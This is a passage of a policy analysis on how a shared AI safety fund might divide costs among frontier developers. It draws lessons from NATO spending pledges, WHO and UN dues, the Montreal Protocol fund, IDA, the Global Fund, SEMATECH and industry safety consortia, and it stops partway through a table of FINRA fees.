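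Becker (2024), in *Pledge and Forget?*, tries to separate the effect of NATO's spending pledge from that of the Russian threat by comparing Denmark and Norway, which made the pledge, with Finland and Sweden, which were then outside NATO. All four Nordic countries had reason to worry about Russia, so if the pledge made no difference, their spending should have changed in similar ways. Becker concludes that the pledge did raise spending, particularly on equipment, and attributes this to the ways NATO gives allies to influence one another's defence plans in public and in private.

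The comparison is clever but covers only four countries. Denmark and Norway were also under American pressure that Finland and Sweden largely escaped, which may explain part of the difference. However, Finland and Sweden had no allies obliged to defend them, which gave them an extra reason to spend and would make the pledge look weaker than it was. Becker worked at the US mission to NATO when the allies made the pledge, according to FPRI's *In Conversation with Amb Doug Lute and Col Jordan Becker* (2024). His involvement doesn't invalidate the finding, but a test by somebody else would be welcome.

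Becker, Poast and Haesebrouck (2025), in *Setting targets*, ask why allies agreed to the pledge and largely kept it when nobody could enforce it. They borrow an explanation from research on environmental treaties, where a country's position depends on how vulnerable it is to the problem and how much acting would cost. On this view, a pledge works best on members that already have a strong interest in paying, which is less encouraging for a safety fund that needs to attract reluctant developers.

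### Russia's wars and American threats

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had a much larger effect on defence spending than the 2014 Wales summit. European allies and Canada increased their spending by 33 percent in real terms between 2014 and 2022, and by 54 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to CSIS. That is 3.6 percent a year before the invasion and 15.5 percent a year after it. The target was 2 percent of GDP for nearly all of that time.

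Fear of Russia also explains the differences between countries much better than the formula does. Lithuania and Spain were both in NATO in 2025 and had heard the same American complaints. Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, is now spending more than 5 percent of GDP on defense, while Spain, at the other end of Europe, has refused the new target. For AI, the equivalent would be a serious accident or a clear warning sign, and developers that felt less exposed to it would probably still hold back funding.

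The effect of American threats is harder to assess. *Is European NATO Really Free-riding* recounts that Donald Trump threatened during his first term to withdraw American support for the alliance's mutual defence clause. A year after that term ended, only seven countries spent 2 percent of GDP on defence. The threats may have contributed to the slow growth in spending before 2022, but they didn't get many countries to the target by themselves.

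After Trump returned to office in 2025, the threats coincided with a war in Europe. European and Canadian defence spending rose by nearly 20 percent that year. The US government is reviewing how many of its roughly 80,000 troops to keep in Europe. Its top defence policy official told the Senate in September 2026 that the campaign for higher allied spending "appears to be working", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon policy chief says NATO allies back Europe defence shift*. That official was defending the policy, and nobody has yet shown how much of the increase the campaign caused.

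Plümper and Neumayer thought the United States could never credibly threaten to abandon its allies while it shared their interests, because abandoning them would harm it too. Trump made the threat more believable by casting doubt on whether those interests were still shared. But a country that no longer counts on American protection has to pay for more of its own defence whether or not it has promised to, so higher European spending could be a sign that cooperation is weakening.

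The condition attached to the threats is also unclear. The Pentagon sent allies a questionnaire to assess their loyalty to the president's policies as well as their military contributions. A country that reached 3.5 percent could still lose American troops for having restricted the use of its bases during the war with Iran, so it has less reason to reach that level. Rachel Ellehuus, who heads the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said in PBS's *Hegseth appears out of step in criticisms of NATO allies* that the "protection racket framing" damages trust in the American commitment.

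A threat to withdraw protection would be hard to reproduce in a safety fund, because frontier developers don't protect one another and most would be pleased to see a rival leave the market. A government could come closer to such a threat, for instance by buying AI systems only from companies that had paid their share.

### Pledges for a single war

The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 had no formula for sharing costs. The United States did most of the fighting and asked other governments to cover the cost, about $61 billion on top of its normal military spending. They promised about $54 billion. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait offered between $16 billion and $17 billion each, Japan $10 billion, Germany about $6.5 billion, the United Arab Emirates about $4 billion and South Korea less than half a billion.

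They paid nearly all of it by early 1992, some of it in fuel and transport. One of the few disputes was over currency. Japan had budgeted its largest instalment in yen, and when the yen fell against the dollar, the Japanese and US governments argued over who should make up the difference.

This result is surprising for open-ended pledges, because the United States would probably have fought without the money, so a selfish government should have offered little or nothing. In *Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War*, Bennett, Lepgold and Unger (1994) compared several explanations for why so many governments contributed. Kuwait's government wanted its country back, and Saudi Arabia feared it would be invaded next. Germany and Japan contributed mainly because they depended on the United States for their security. Domestic politics shaped what each could offer, and both sent money partly because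 their constitutions and public opinion made it very hard to send troops.

The American pressure was direct. In September 1990 the House of Representatives voted to begin withdrawing troops from Japan unless Japan paid the full cost of keeping them there. Within days Japan raised its offer from $1 billion to $4 billion. The United States also rewarded contributors. It forgave about $7 billion of military debt owed by Egypt, which had sent soldiers.

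These pledges were unusually easy to collect because the war was short, its cost was known soon afterwards, a single powerful government did the collecting, and nobody had to keep paying year after year. A safety fund might raise money in the same way for a one-off project, such as a secure testing facility, if a government with influence over the developers asked for it. The Gulf War offers little reason to think that this approach would fund a permanent research programme.

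NATO's support for Ukraine is closer to a continuing commitment. In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), the allies pledged €70 billion in military equipment, assistance and training for 2026, without saying how much each would give. They said this support must be "equitable", but included no formula to make it so. Much of the total came from existing commitments, according to The Kyiv Independent's *NATO announces 70 billion-euro Ukraine aid pledge* (2026), and about half was an EU loan.

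In November the allies were still about €8 billion short of their €70 billion goal. LB.ua's *Рютте* (2026) reports that the gap was down to €3 billion by 2 December, after more talks and new contributions. Reaching 96 percent of the goal is a good result for a pledge with no formula, but it took repeated appeals during a war on the alliance's border, and offers of aid can take time to become deliveries. The allies have promised at least €70 billion for 2027, so Rutte will soon have to start asking for contributions again.

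## The record of international funds: assessed shares, voluntary pledges and mixtures

The funds most like a shared AI safety fund collect money from many governments and spend it centrally. Four of them divide costs among donors in different ways. The World Health Organization (WHO) charges its members dues and accepts voluntary gifts. The Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, charges richer countries by formula. Donors to the International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that supports the poorest countries, negotiate their shares. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria depends on pledges. The United States has been a leading donor to all four, and at three it has paid late, pledged less or left.

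### Dues and gifts at the WHO

The WHO calls its dues assessed contributions. According to WHO's *Assessed contributions*, it sets them by adapting a United Nations scale, based mainly on GDP, to its own 196 members and associate members. Governments and private donors also give voluntarily, often earmarking the money for particular programmes.

Members' dues covered only 16 percent of WHO's budget in 2020–21 (WHO, 2025). The organisation found it hard to run long projects on unpredictable money from a small set of donors. In 2022 its members agreed to raise dues in steps until they cover half of the core budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. They have approved two increases of 20 percent each and will decide on the next one in May 2027.

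WHO's members are still far from their target. The draft bills for 2026 in WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025) imply that members other than the United States owe about $1.07 billion over two years, roughly a quarter of the $4.2 billion base budget. The news site Health Policy Watch put the share at 40 percent, which doesn't fit those bills. Two budget rounds remain before the deadline, so dues would have to rise by about 40 percent in each unless the budget shrinks.

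The dues have brought in much more money from China. Its share in the draft rises from 15.3 to 20 percent, and with the general increase its annual bill goes from $87.6 million to $137.8 million. China is now the largest payer of dues but far from one of the largest voluntary donors, according to AFP's *OMS* (2026). No other case offers better evidence for formulas, because here the government, organisation and year are the same under both rules.

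The United States, by contrast, used to give far more than its dues. It was expected to provide $750.9 million for 2024–25, of which $490.3 million was voluntary, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO*. If the WHO had taken only dues, it would have asked the United States, its most generous member, for about a third as much.

However, earmarked gifts, unlike dues, let donors choose what the WHO does with the money, so donors may have given some of that $490 million to gain influence. Dues can also replace gifts. A government that owes $10 million more under the formula might give $10 million less voluntarily, which would leave the WHO with the same total income but more freedom in how to spend it.

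A safety fund could use the same mixture, with a modest required contribution from every member, set by formula, and voluntary payments on top. The formula would raise some money from developers that would otherwise give little. But if donors could earmark all their voluntary payments, the fund might have plenty of money for tests that suit its largest member and very little for other tests.

### When the largest member left

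On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and it formally left a year later. The US health department's (HHS) *Fact Sheet* attributes the withdrawal to the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence. In his order, Trump also objected to "unfairly onerous payments" that were far out of proportion to what other countries paid. A smaller share would have addressed only the complaint about payments, so it might not have kept the United States in.

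The United States left the WHO without paying its dues of $130.3 million for each of 2024 and 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*. The Biden administration had already failed to pay the 2024 dues. When Congress agreed to join in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if the country first paid what it owed for the current year. The other members therefore still treat the United States as a member. According to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*, they agreed in May 2026 to suspend its vote a year later if about $280 million remained unpaid.

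Losing a vote means little to a government that has stopped attending, but it can matter to one that wants to stay. Iran faced the same penalty over $3.29 million and paid enough to keep its vote. But nine other countries had already lost theirs, and nine more besides the United States will lose theirs in 2027 if they don't pay. Many of these countries are very poor or at war and may not have the money.

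Countries that left the WHO and later returned have also paid little to do so. Seven Soviet-bloc states left in 1949 and 1950. The WHO called them "inactive members" and let them return a few years later for a fraction of their unpaid dues. A developer that could leave a safety fund for five years and return on similar terms would have a good reason to leave.

Argentina also gave notice in 2025 that it would leave the WHO, even though the new scale would have cut its bill by 18 percent. The WHO's constitution has no provision for members to leave. The other members took note of Argentina's letter and decided that no further action was desirable for now, according to the WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

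To replace the missing 22 percent of dues in full, the remaining members would have had to pay 28 percent more, or 54 percent more with the planned 20 percent increase. The WHO's staff instead proposed a "78% model", in which each remaining member would pay its own share, including the increase, and no one would replace the American money.

That increase brought in about $180 million over two years (Chakamba, 2025, *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years*). This replaced about 70 percent of the lost American dues but less than a quarter of the total expected from the United States in 2024–25. The WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and shed nearly a quarter of its staff.

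The WHO had 60 percent of the money for the smaller budget in May 2025 and about 90 percent a year later. In October 2026 its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, put the figure at 95 percent and said the two increases in dues had lessened the effect of the funding cuts, according to News' *Eastern Mediterranean hardest hit by attacks on healthcare, funding cuts* (2026). Even the full $4.2 billion would be only 79 percent of the original plan.

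Emergency work, which the WHO funds through separate appeals to donors, did worse. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that this work was $553 million short in May 2026, and that the reserve for the first days of an outbreak held less than $20 million against a target of $100 million. Dues seem to have protected the core of the organisation better than appeals protected its emergency work, although appeals depend heavily on which emergencies are in the news.

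Dues also arrive late. Members had paid only 70 percent of their 2025 bills, leaving $184 million outstanding. If that sum includes the American $130.3 million, the other members owed about $54 million, or 12 percent of their dues. In that case, the formula worked tolerably well for every member except the United States, whose dues mattered most. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) acknowledges that the organization had to rely more on tightly earmarked gifts in 2024–25 to make up for slow payment.

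### A ceiling that didn't prevent arrears

The United Nations has gone further to accommodate its largest payer by capping any one country's share of the regular budget at 22 percent, a ceiling that only the United States reaches. The regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, so the American share is about $760 million.

The lower bill hasn't led to prompt payment. At the end of September 2026 the United States owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). The peacekeeping scale has no such ceiling and sets the US share at 26.15 percent. Congress decided in 1994 to pay no more than 25 percent, and the difference has accumulated as debt ever since.

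At today's rates the disputed part is only about 4 percent of the peacekeeping bill. Political decisions to stop paying do far more damage in any one year. Amiri and Lee (2026) report in *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* that the United States paid the UN nothing in 2025 and $160 million in February 2026. In August it told Congress it planned to pay another $850 million. Its demands were about staffing, reform and the UN's politics. Pete Hegseth similarly tied American dues at NATO to what the allies spent.

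The penalty for late payment does little to prevent this. A country loses its vote in the General Assembly only when it owes at least as much as its bills for the previous two years, according to Outlook India's *US To Pay $850 Million Towards Outstanding UN Dues*. It can therefore stay almost two years behind indefinitely and keep its vote. The rule also doesn't apply to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. A safety fund could suspend voting and early access to new tests after one missed payment, before the debt grew too large to settle.

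In June 2026 the General Assembly changed its financial rules to free about $1.3 billion that the UN would otherwise have credited back to its members. The change eases the UN's cash shortage but does not make members pay sooner.

### Duties that depend on funding

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. All 198 parties remain in it, and they have eliminated 99.5 percent of those substances. Developing countries had contributed little to the problem and worried about the cost of switching to alternatives. The parties gave them later deadlines and, in 1990, created the Multilateral Fund to help pay for the change. Richer countries contribute to the fund according to the UN scale.

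The 1990 amendments also tied the two sides' obligations together. Under Article 5 of the treaty, developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon" the promised finance and technology transfer. If a developing country has done everything practicable and still can't comply because that help was inadequate, it can notify the treaty's secretariat. The parties must then decide at their next meeting what to do, and until they decide, nobody can start proceedings against the country for failing to comply.

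This is a conditional pledge made by the recipients. Donors gain from a healthy ozone layer wherever the chemicals come from, so underfunding the programme risks more pollution that harms their own citizens. But the condition links recipients to donors as a group and does not stop a single donor from hoping that the others will pay, so the fund also needs a scale of assessed shares.

A safety fund could copy this arrangement. Smaller developers might agree to run expensive tests before each release if the fund paid for them. The large developers would then be paying for careful behaviour by others, which they want but can't provide themselves.

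Before each round, an expert panel estimates what developing countries will need to meet their obligations over the next three years, as the Ozone Secretariat's *MOP37* describes. The parties use that estimate to negotiate the size of the round. For 2027–29, the panel estimated a need of between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The parties settled on $695 million in the early hours of 7 November 2026.

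The table compares this round with the previous one. The earlier figures come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*, and the later ones come from its summary of the November meeting.

| Round | Total ($ million) | New contributions | Carried over, interest and other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–26 | 965 | 526 | 439 |
| 2027–29 | 695 | 360 | 335 |

New contributions fell by 32 percent, and the total covers between 41 and 57 percent of the estimated need. The scale fixed each donor's share of the total, but donors could still agree on a smaller total. The fund was also holding a lot of unspent money, which made it harder to argue for more. Rounds before 2024 had averaged about $500 million, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023).

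The new round begins in January 2027, and nobody yet knows whether the largest donors will pay their shares or whether developing countries will invoke Article 5 over the shortfall. The treaty's full membership is also only partly due to the fund, because the treaty restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, which gave producers and importers another good reason to join.

### Donors that pay in step

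IDA makes grants and very cheap loans, so it has to raise new money from donors every three years, in what it calls a replenishment. Donors negotiate the total and the shares together. The sixth replenishment, for July 1980 to June 1983, was to raise $12 billion. Hansard (1980), the record of the British Parliament, lists $3.24 billion from the United States (27 percent), $1.76 billion from Japan, $1.5 billion from Germany and $1.21 billion from Britain.

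One of the agreement's two conditions protecting donors from paying alone worked as a minimum participation clause, because the replenishment couldn't start without the United States. By July 1980, Congress had not authorised the money. By December, several other governments had offered to pay part of their contributions early so that IDA could go on lending, according to a minister (Hansard 1980). They had done the same in earlier rounds. In March 1981, Britain approved its first instalment as part of a collective "bridging" arrangement among the donors other than the United States (Hansard 1981).

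The other condition applied once the replenishment was running. Congress eventually authorised the full $3.24 billion, but American law made the commitment subject to appropriations (Counsel Stack, *22 U.S.C. § 284o*), so Congress still had to vote the money each year. Congress did not provide the first two instalments in full. Lord Trefgarne explained to the House of Lords (Hansard) that, in that case, IDA could commit the other donors' money only in proportion to what the United States had supplied.

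Consider a fund of 100 in which the largest member owes 25 and pays only 10. The others can respond in several ways.

| What the other members do | They pay | Size of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Pay their own shares | 75 | 85 |
| Make up the difference | 90 | 100 |
| Pay pro rata (10/25, or 40 percent) | 30 | 40 |

Under the pro rata rule, if the largest member withholds 15, the fund loses 60. This gives a selfish member a much stronger incentive to pay its full share, because it would do so if each unit in the fund was worth more than 0.25 to it, rather than more than 1 without the rule. But the rule also gives a hostile member more power to shrink a fund it dislikes. At IDA's actual shares, each dollar the United States held back froze another $2.70.

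The other donors carried out the threat, at least for a while. In February 1982 a member of the British Parliament asked Geoffrey Howe, the chancellor, to help reverse a one-third cut in IDA's lending capacity. Howe refused, saying that under the agreement contributions should "move in step" (Hansard 1982).

IDA had planned to commit $12.4 billion to projects over the three years but committed only $9.5 billion, according to World Bank records of a later donors' meeting. Part of the gap came from a stronger dollar, which reduced the dollar value of what other countries had promised. The rest of the money arrived over a longer period than planned. For the extra year, 30 donors made special arrangements that prevented another sharp drop in lending.

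The clause mostly spread the shortfall to other countries' contributions. Congress might have paid even less without it, but there's little sign that the prospect of freezing other countries' money made Congress pay sooner. The donors made exceptions before the replenishment began and again at the end, once the loss to poor countries became too uncomfortable. Scott Barrett's theory predicts that donors will relent like this, because those that value a fund hurt themselves by punishing a defaulter for long.

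In the next round, burden sharing held down contributions before any donor had missed a payment. The United States capped its contribution at $750 million a year and 25 percent of the total, which implied a replenishment of $9 billion over three years. Every other donor was willing to support $12 billion, according to a World Bank transcript. But they insisted on burden sharing, and none of them wanted the American share to fall too far.

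The United States' quarter share of a $12 billion fund would have been $3 billion. By offering $2.25 billion, it saved $750 million, but the fund lost $3 billion. Fixed percentages therefore let the least willing large donor set the total, just as the lowest proposal did in the laboratory games where it bound the whole group. Thomas Schelling's idea of fixing shares and leaving the total open works well for a member that wants the fund to grow, but badly when a large member wants it to shrink.

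Donors have since become used to a smaller American share. In the replenishment that ended in December 2024, the United States pledged $4 billion, or 17 percent of the $23.7 billion that donors promised, according to Bretton Woods Project's *IDA21 replenishment limps to conclusion with amid wider aid cuts* (2024). Norway raised its pledge by 50 percent and South Korea by 45 percent, but the total rose by only $200 million.

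AI developers could avoid one of IDA's problems, which is that a government can sign an agreement in good faith and then find that its legislature won't pay. A company's managers can usually commit its money by contract. If developers adopted a pro rata clause, they would be wise to limit it, for example by letting the others cut their payments by at most a quarter, so that the largest member would still have a reason to pay but couldn't close the fund by itself.

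### A cap that works as a match

The Global Fund buys medicines, tests and mosquito nets, mostly for poorer countries. Every three years it announces a fundraising target, and each donor decides how much to give instead of being assigned a fixed share.

American law caps the US contribution to the Global Fund at one-third of the total. Congress wanted other donors to carry most of the cost, but the cap also acts as a matching offer, since the United States can give one dollar for every two from everyone else. Aidspan, a group that monitors the Fund, describes the cap as a matching mechanism.

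At a summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the Global Fund raised $11.34 billion against a target of $18 billion. The American pledge was $4.6 billion, down from $6 billion in the previous round, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States* (2025). Even this smaller pledge exceeded the ceiling. Think Global Health's *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment* calculated that other donors had to contribute another $2.46 billion to release all of it. Total pledges had reached $12.65 billion by the end of March 2026, according to a Global Fund progress report. The table shows what each total meant under the ceiling, in billions of dollars.

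| | All pledges | Pledges from others | Most the United States could pay | American money still blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 11.34 | 6.74 | 3.37 | 1.23 |
| End of March 2026 | 12.65 | 8.05 | 4.03 | 0.58 |

Other donors added $1.31 billion after the summit, but the ceiling probably didn't prompt all of it. Several large donors, including France, Japan and the European Commission, hadn't yet announced anything in November and would probably have given anyway. Britain co-hosted the summit and still cut its own pledge by £150 million, according to i-Base's *Global Fund announces $11.3 billion in pledges for 8th round of funding*. While the ceiling was binding, each pound Britain held back could also cost the fund 50 pence of American money.

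The match is a rather weak incentive for a donor that counts only its own benefit. A dollar given adds $1.50 to the fund, so the donor has to value each dollar in the fund at 67 cents or more for giving to be worthwhile. A match of this size would not change the decision of any of the five developers, each of which values a unit at 0.4. Governments mostly give to the Global Fund to help other countries, so a 50 percent bonus may matter more to them.

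The ceiling applied in both rounds, so comparing them can't reveal its effect. Testing it would require donors that faced different matching rates, or a round in which the rule suddenly changed. Its main benefit might be in Washington, where supporters of the fund can tell Congress that other countries are paying two-thirds.

In 2026 several donors to the Global Fund still hadn't fully paid what they pledged in the previous round, and the Fund was trying to find out why. This is a milder version of the WHO's problem with unpaid dues. Unlike a WHO member that falls behind, a donor that breaks a pledge to the Global Fund doesn't build up a legal debt, and it has more freedom to promise less next time.

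### Why the four funds can't settle the question

Ten months after ordering the United States out of the WHO, the Trump administration pledged $4.6 billion to the Global Fund. The WHO had been charging the United States about $130 million a year. The decision could reflect how the two organizations collect money, since a government may dislike being billed and give more when it can choose the amount. It could also reflect what they do, because the administration had complaints about the WHO that it didn't have about the Global Fund, which deals with three diseases and can count the people it treats.

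Comparing funding rounds held at different times is just as misleading. Donors gave IDA, which negotiates shares, 1 percent more in its latest round, while new contributions to the Multilateral Fund, which uses a formula, fell by 32 percent. This is weak evidence that negotiated shares work better than a formula, because the two rounds took place under different conditions. IDA's donors finished in December 2024, a month before Trump returned to office. The Multilateral Fund's donors met almost two years later, after governments had cut aid in many areas.

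Members also choose their own funding rules. Governments probably accept a formula most easily when the bill is small or when they trust one another, and either would make formulas look better than they are. The bias can also make formulas look worse. WHO members voted for higher dues because voluntary funding was already causing trouble, so a researcher who compared organisations by the share of their funding that comes from dues might find that those with rising dues were in the worst financial shape.

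The incentive to free ride also depends on a fund's purpose. Most of the benefit from IDA and the Global Fund goes to people in countries that pay little or nothing, and donors contribute out of generosity or for diplomatic reasons. The Multilateral Fund is a closer parallel to AI safety, since the countries that pay are also protecting themselves. But it has an advantage that a safety fund would lack, because experts can estimate the cost of replacing a known list of chemicals and the job has an end.

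The four funds provide fewer than four independent tests, because the US Congress and a few American presidents made most of the decisions that disrupted them. A fund with five developers would depend on its largest member at least as much, and one change of chief executive could determine whether any rule appeared to work.

Comparisons inside a single organisation avoid some of these problems. China's dues and gifts at the WHO are one example, and the planned increases in dues could provide a better one. The formula raises new money if the governments whose dues rise the most keep up their voluntary gifts, but the total stays the same if they cut those gifts by the same amount. The increase for 2026–27 is a poor test because the largest donor left in the same period. The increase that members will vote on in May 2027 may be more informative if no other member leaves.

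## The record of competing companies that paid for shared work

Frontier developers compete with one another for customers, which governments that share a fund don't usually do. Consortia of rival companies are therefore a closer comparison for a safety fund than most treaties, and a few of these consortia have charged their members fixed shares for years.

### One percent of chip sales

In the early 1980s Japanese chipmakers rapidly took market share from American ones, and the US Defense Department worried about depending on foreign chips. The American industry responded in 1987 by founding SEMATECH, a research consortium to improve how its members made chips. Tech Monitor reported that under the trade association's original plan, each member would pay 1 percent of its annual sales to raise $125 million a year, provided that the government matched that amount. The plan therefore combined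 a fixed share with a condition, but the condition depended on government funding rather than on what rivals paid.

The association hoped for 20 to 30 members and got 14, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. The Defense Department paid up to $100 million a year, just under half of a budget of roughly $200 million, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow 1996). Each member owed 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

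| Member's annual chip sales | Dues | Dues as a percentage of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | 5 |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1 |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1 |
| $3 billion | $15 million | 0.5 |

The minimum dues made membership expensive for small firms. Executives at companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford the dues, or spare their best engineers for a year or more at SEMATECH's site in Texas. Small firms might also have had little say over the research. SEMATECH admitted only US-owned firms, so it turned away Hitachi's American subsidiary, which wanted to join.

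Members lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each. Several executives thought its technology spread most easily through this personal contact, which outsiders didn't get. SEMATECH didn't design or sell chips, so its members could keep competing on products.

### What the dues bought

At first, SEMATECH kept its results from non-members. Equipment makers that developed a product with its help couldn't sell it to outsiders for a year. Only members could license SEMATECH's knowledge for the first two years. After fierce criticism, SEMATECH suspended the equipment rule in late 1991 and also dropped the licensing rule. Members kept the right to buy new equipment first, which put them six to nine months ahead.

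Irwin and Klenow use a simple model to show why a firm might join. If 14 equal firms each pay 1 percent of their sales and the government doubles the money, the pool is worth 28 percent of one firm's sales. Let $\theta$ be the amount of its own research that a member can drop for each dollar in the pool. The member then saves $28\theta$ percent of its sales and pays 1 percent, so its total research spending falls by

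$$(28\theta - 1) \text{ percent of sales}$$

Joining is worthwhile if $\theta$ is above about 0.036. But a member that chose its own payment would get back only $2\theta$ for each dollar it paid, so it would pay as little as it could. Irwin and Klenow conclude that such an arrangement needs a minimum payment.

Irwin and Klenow then tested whether members spent less on research. Members' total spending should have risen if SEMATECH committed them to extra research that benefits everyone, and fallen if it saved them from each doing the same work. The study compared research spending at 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for each firm's age, its past spending and changes across the industry. Relative to non-members, members' spending fell by between 1.0 and 1.8 percent of sales. Taking 1.4 percent as typical, Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH reduced members' research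 spending by about $300 million a year. That reduction is relative to what members would otherwise have spent. Their actual spending rose slightly as a share of sales, while other firms' rose much more.

*SEMATECH Revisited*, a later assessment, calls this effect small and only marginally significant. That seems a little harsh, since the four main estimates are between 2.6 and 3.8 standard errors from zero. A bigger weakness is that the data included only 6 of the 14 members, and firms had chosen whether to join. Irwin and Klenow also polled all 14 members. Of the five that replied, three said their dues had come out of an unchanged research budget, and two said membership had let them spend less on research.

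In the model, a fall of 1.4 percent of sales implies a $\theta$ of about 0.086, so each dollar in the pool replaced about 9 cents of a member's own research. At that rate, a member paid 1 percent of its sales in dues and saved 2.4 percent. Without the federal money, it would have saved 1.2 percent, still slightly more than it paid. But a member would have done better to leave if outsiders could get more than about 63 percent of the benefit for free.

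Lower spending was probably a success for the chipmakers, because they got the same knowledge for less money. A safety fund could likewise save five developers from each building the same test. But developers might also use the fund to justify cutting safety work that it doesn't replace. To detect this, the fund would need reliable figures on how much each member spends on its own safety work.

### Who left, and what happened without the subsidy

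LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that it had shifted from developing manufacturing processes towards giving cash to equipment companies. In 1991 about $130 million of SEMATECH's $233 million budget went to projects with equipment companies, up from less than $30 million two years earlier.

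Better equipment that anyone can buy is much closer to a public good than a process that only members know. The first two firms to leave did so within months of the end of the one-year equipment rule, which fits the arithmetic above. But members had to give two years' notice, so these firms may have decided to leave while the rule was still in force. They said they objected to how SEMATECH spent the money, and a fairer formula wouldn't have resolved that.

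The other 11 members stayed, and in July 1994 SEMATECH's board voted to continue without federal funding, according to *SEMATECH 1987–1997*, its final report to the Defense Department. Reports at the time suggested that the subsidy would have ended after ten years anyway. Members had been paying about $100 million a year. International SEMATECH, which admitted foreign firms, and a sister programme later had a combined budget of about $80 million, shared by 15 companies, according to Semiconductor Digest. If that money came mostly from dues, private funding fell by only about a fifth when the federal match ended. The match seems to have mattered more for starting the consortium and determining its size than for keeping companies in it.

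Some members thought membership was worth the money. Intel believed it had saved between $200 million and $300 million in return for about $17 million a year. Membership still changed a lot over the decades, and a notice in the Federal Register (2015) listed ten companies that had withdrawn.

### Oil companies after a disaster

The blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers, and BP took 12 weeks to cap the well. Six days after BP capped it, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell promised $1 billion for equipment to contain the next such leak in the Gulf of Mexico (ConocoPhillips, *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico*, 2010). Each company would pay a quarter of the initial money (McNulty, *Oil groups form $1bn spill response unit*, 2010). They expected running costs to be extra.

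The four set up a non-profit, the Marine Well Containment Company, and invited other oil companies to join. New members got equal ownership and shared the development and running costs, and any that joined after 31 March 2011 would pay a surcharge (Marine Well Containment Company, 2011). BP and five others joined before the deadline. *Marine Well Containment Company*, a presentation by the company's chief executive, shows ten members with an equal share and an equal vote (Massey, 2011). If they also split the first $1 billion equally, each paid $100 million instead of the $250 million each founder would have paid without new members, which gave the founders a good reason to recruit.

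Equal shares suited the largest companies better than the rest. Many smaller drillers worried about cost and access, and were drawn to a cheaper, lower-capacity system run by the contractor Helix. JPT's *Cooperative Containment Groups* lists 13 members of the Helix group. A company could also join neither group and pay the Marine Well Containment Company for access one well at a time.

An oil company couldn't drill in deep water without access to containment equipment. Under the current federal rule, published by FindLaw, a company that drills from a floating rig must show that it can obtain and deploy this equipment before it gets a permit, but it doesn't have to join a shared program. By April 2011, regulators had approved four permits that relied on the Marine Well Containment Company's system, according to The Maritime Executive's *Marine Well Containment Company Establishes Membership*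 (2011). A government could similarly require AI developers to show that they have access to approved outside testers before they release a model. Each developer would then have to pay for that access through either a common fund or a rival service.

Fear of another spill may have motivated the founders as much as regulation did. The two are hard to separate, because the government had also imposed a moratorium on drilling and the companies wanted to get back to work. But fear tends to fade. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter from the national commission that investigated the spill, says that after the Exxon Valdez tanker disaster of 1989, the industry promised money for research on spill response but soon forgot its promise. The commission worried that the Marine Well Containment Company might also neglect research, since nobody had made clear how much it would spend on it. The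 federal rule partly guards against this by requiring companies to test the devices that cap a leaking well every quarter, but it doesn't make them pay for better ones.

### Insurance that depends on membership

American nuclear utilities responded to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. Each utility pays according to how many reactors it owns, and INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for the oil industry.

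Insurance gives utilities a strong reason to stay in INPO. The industry's mutual insurer requires plant owners to be active INPO members or show that they have equivalent oversight. No utility had tried the second option by the time the commission reported. The insurer also charges less for plants that INPO rates highly. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' 26 chief executives in a private room and reveals every plant's grade. Any executive whose plant got the second-worst grade has to explain why on the spot.

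Nuclear utilities have a better record of remaining members than SEMATECH's companies do. But a serious accident at one nuclear plant could threaten every other plant's future, and utilities had less to gain from a rival's troubles than AI developers do. An AI safety fund would also need an insurer that developers couldn't easily replace.

### A levy that brokers can't refuse

Most American stockbrokers have to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that supervises them and gets no money from taxpayers. According to a guide by the SEC, the government's securities regulator, a broker must join a self-regulatory organisation before it starts business. Some firms that trade only on exchanges can join those exchanges instead of FINRA.

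FINRA's main charges depend on a firm's revenue, trading and number of registered staff, because all three affect the cost of supervising it (SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change*, 2024). The table uses the 2026 revenue rates in FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule*. Each rate applies only to the revenue within its band.

| Firm's annual revenue | Revenue-based fee | Fee as a percentage of revenue |
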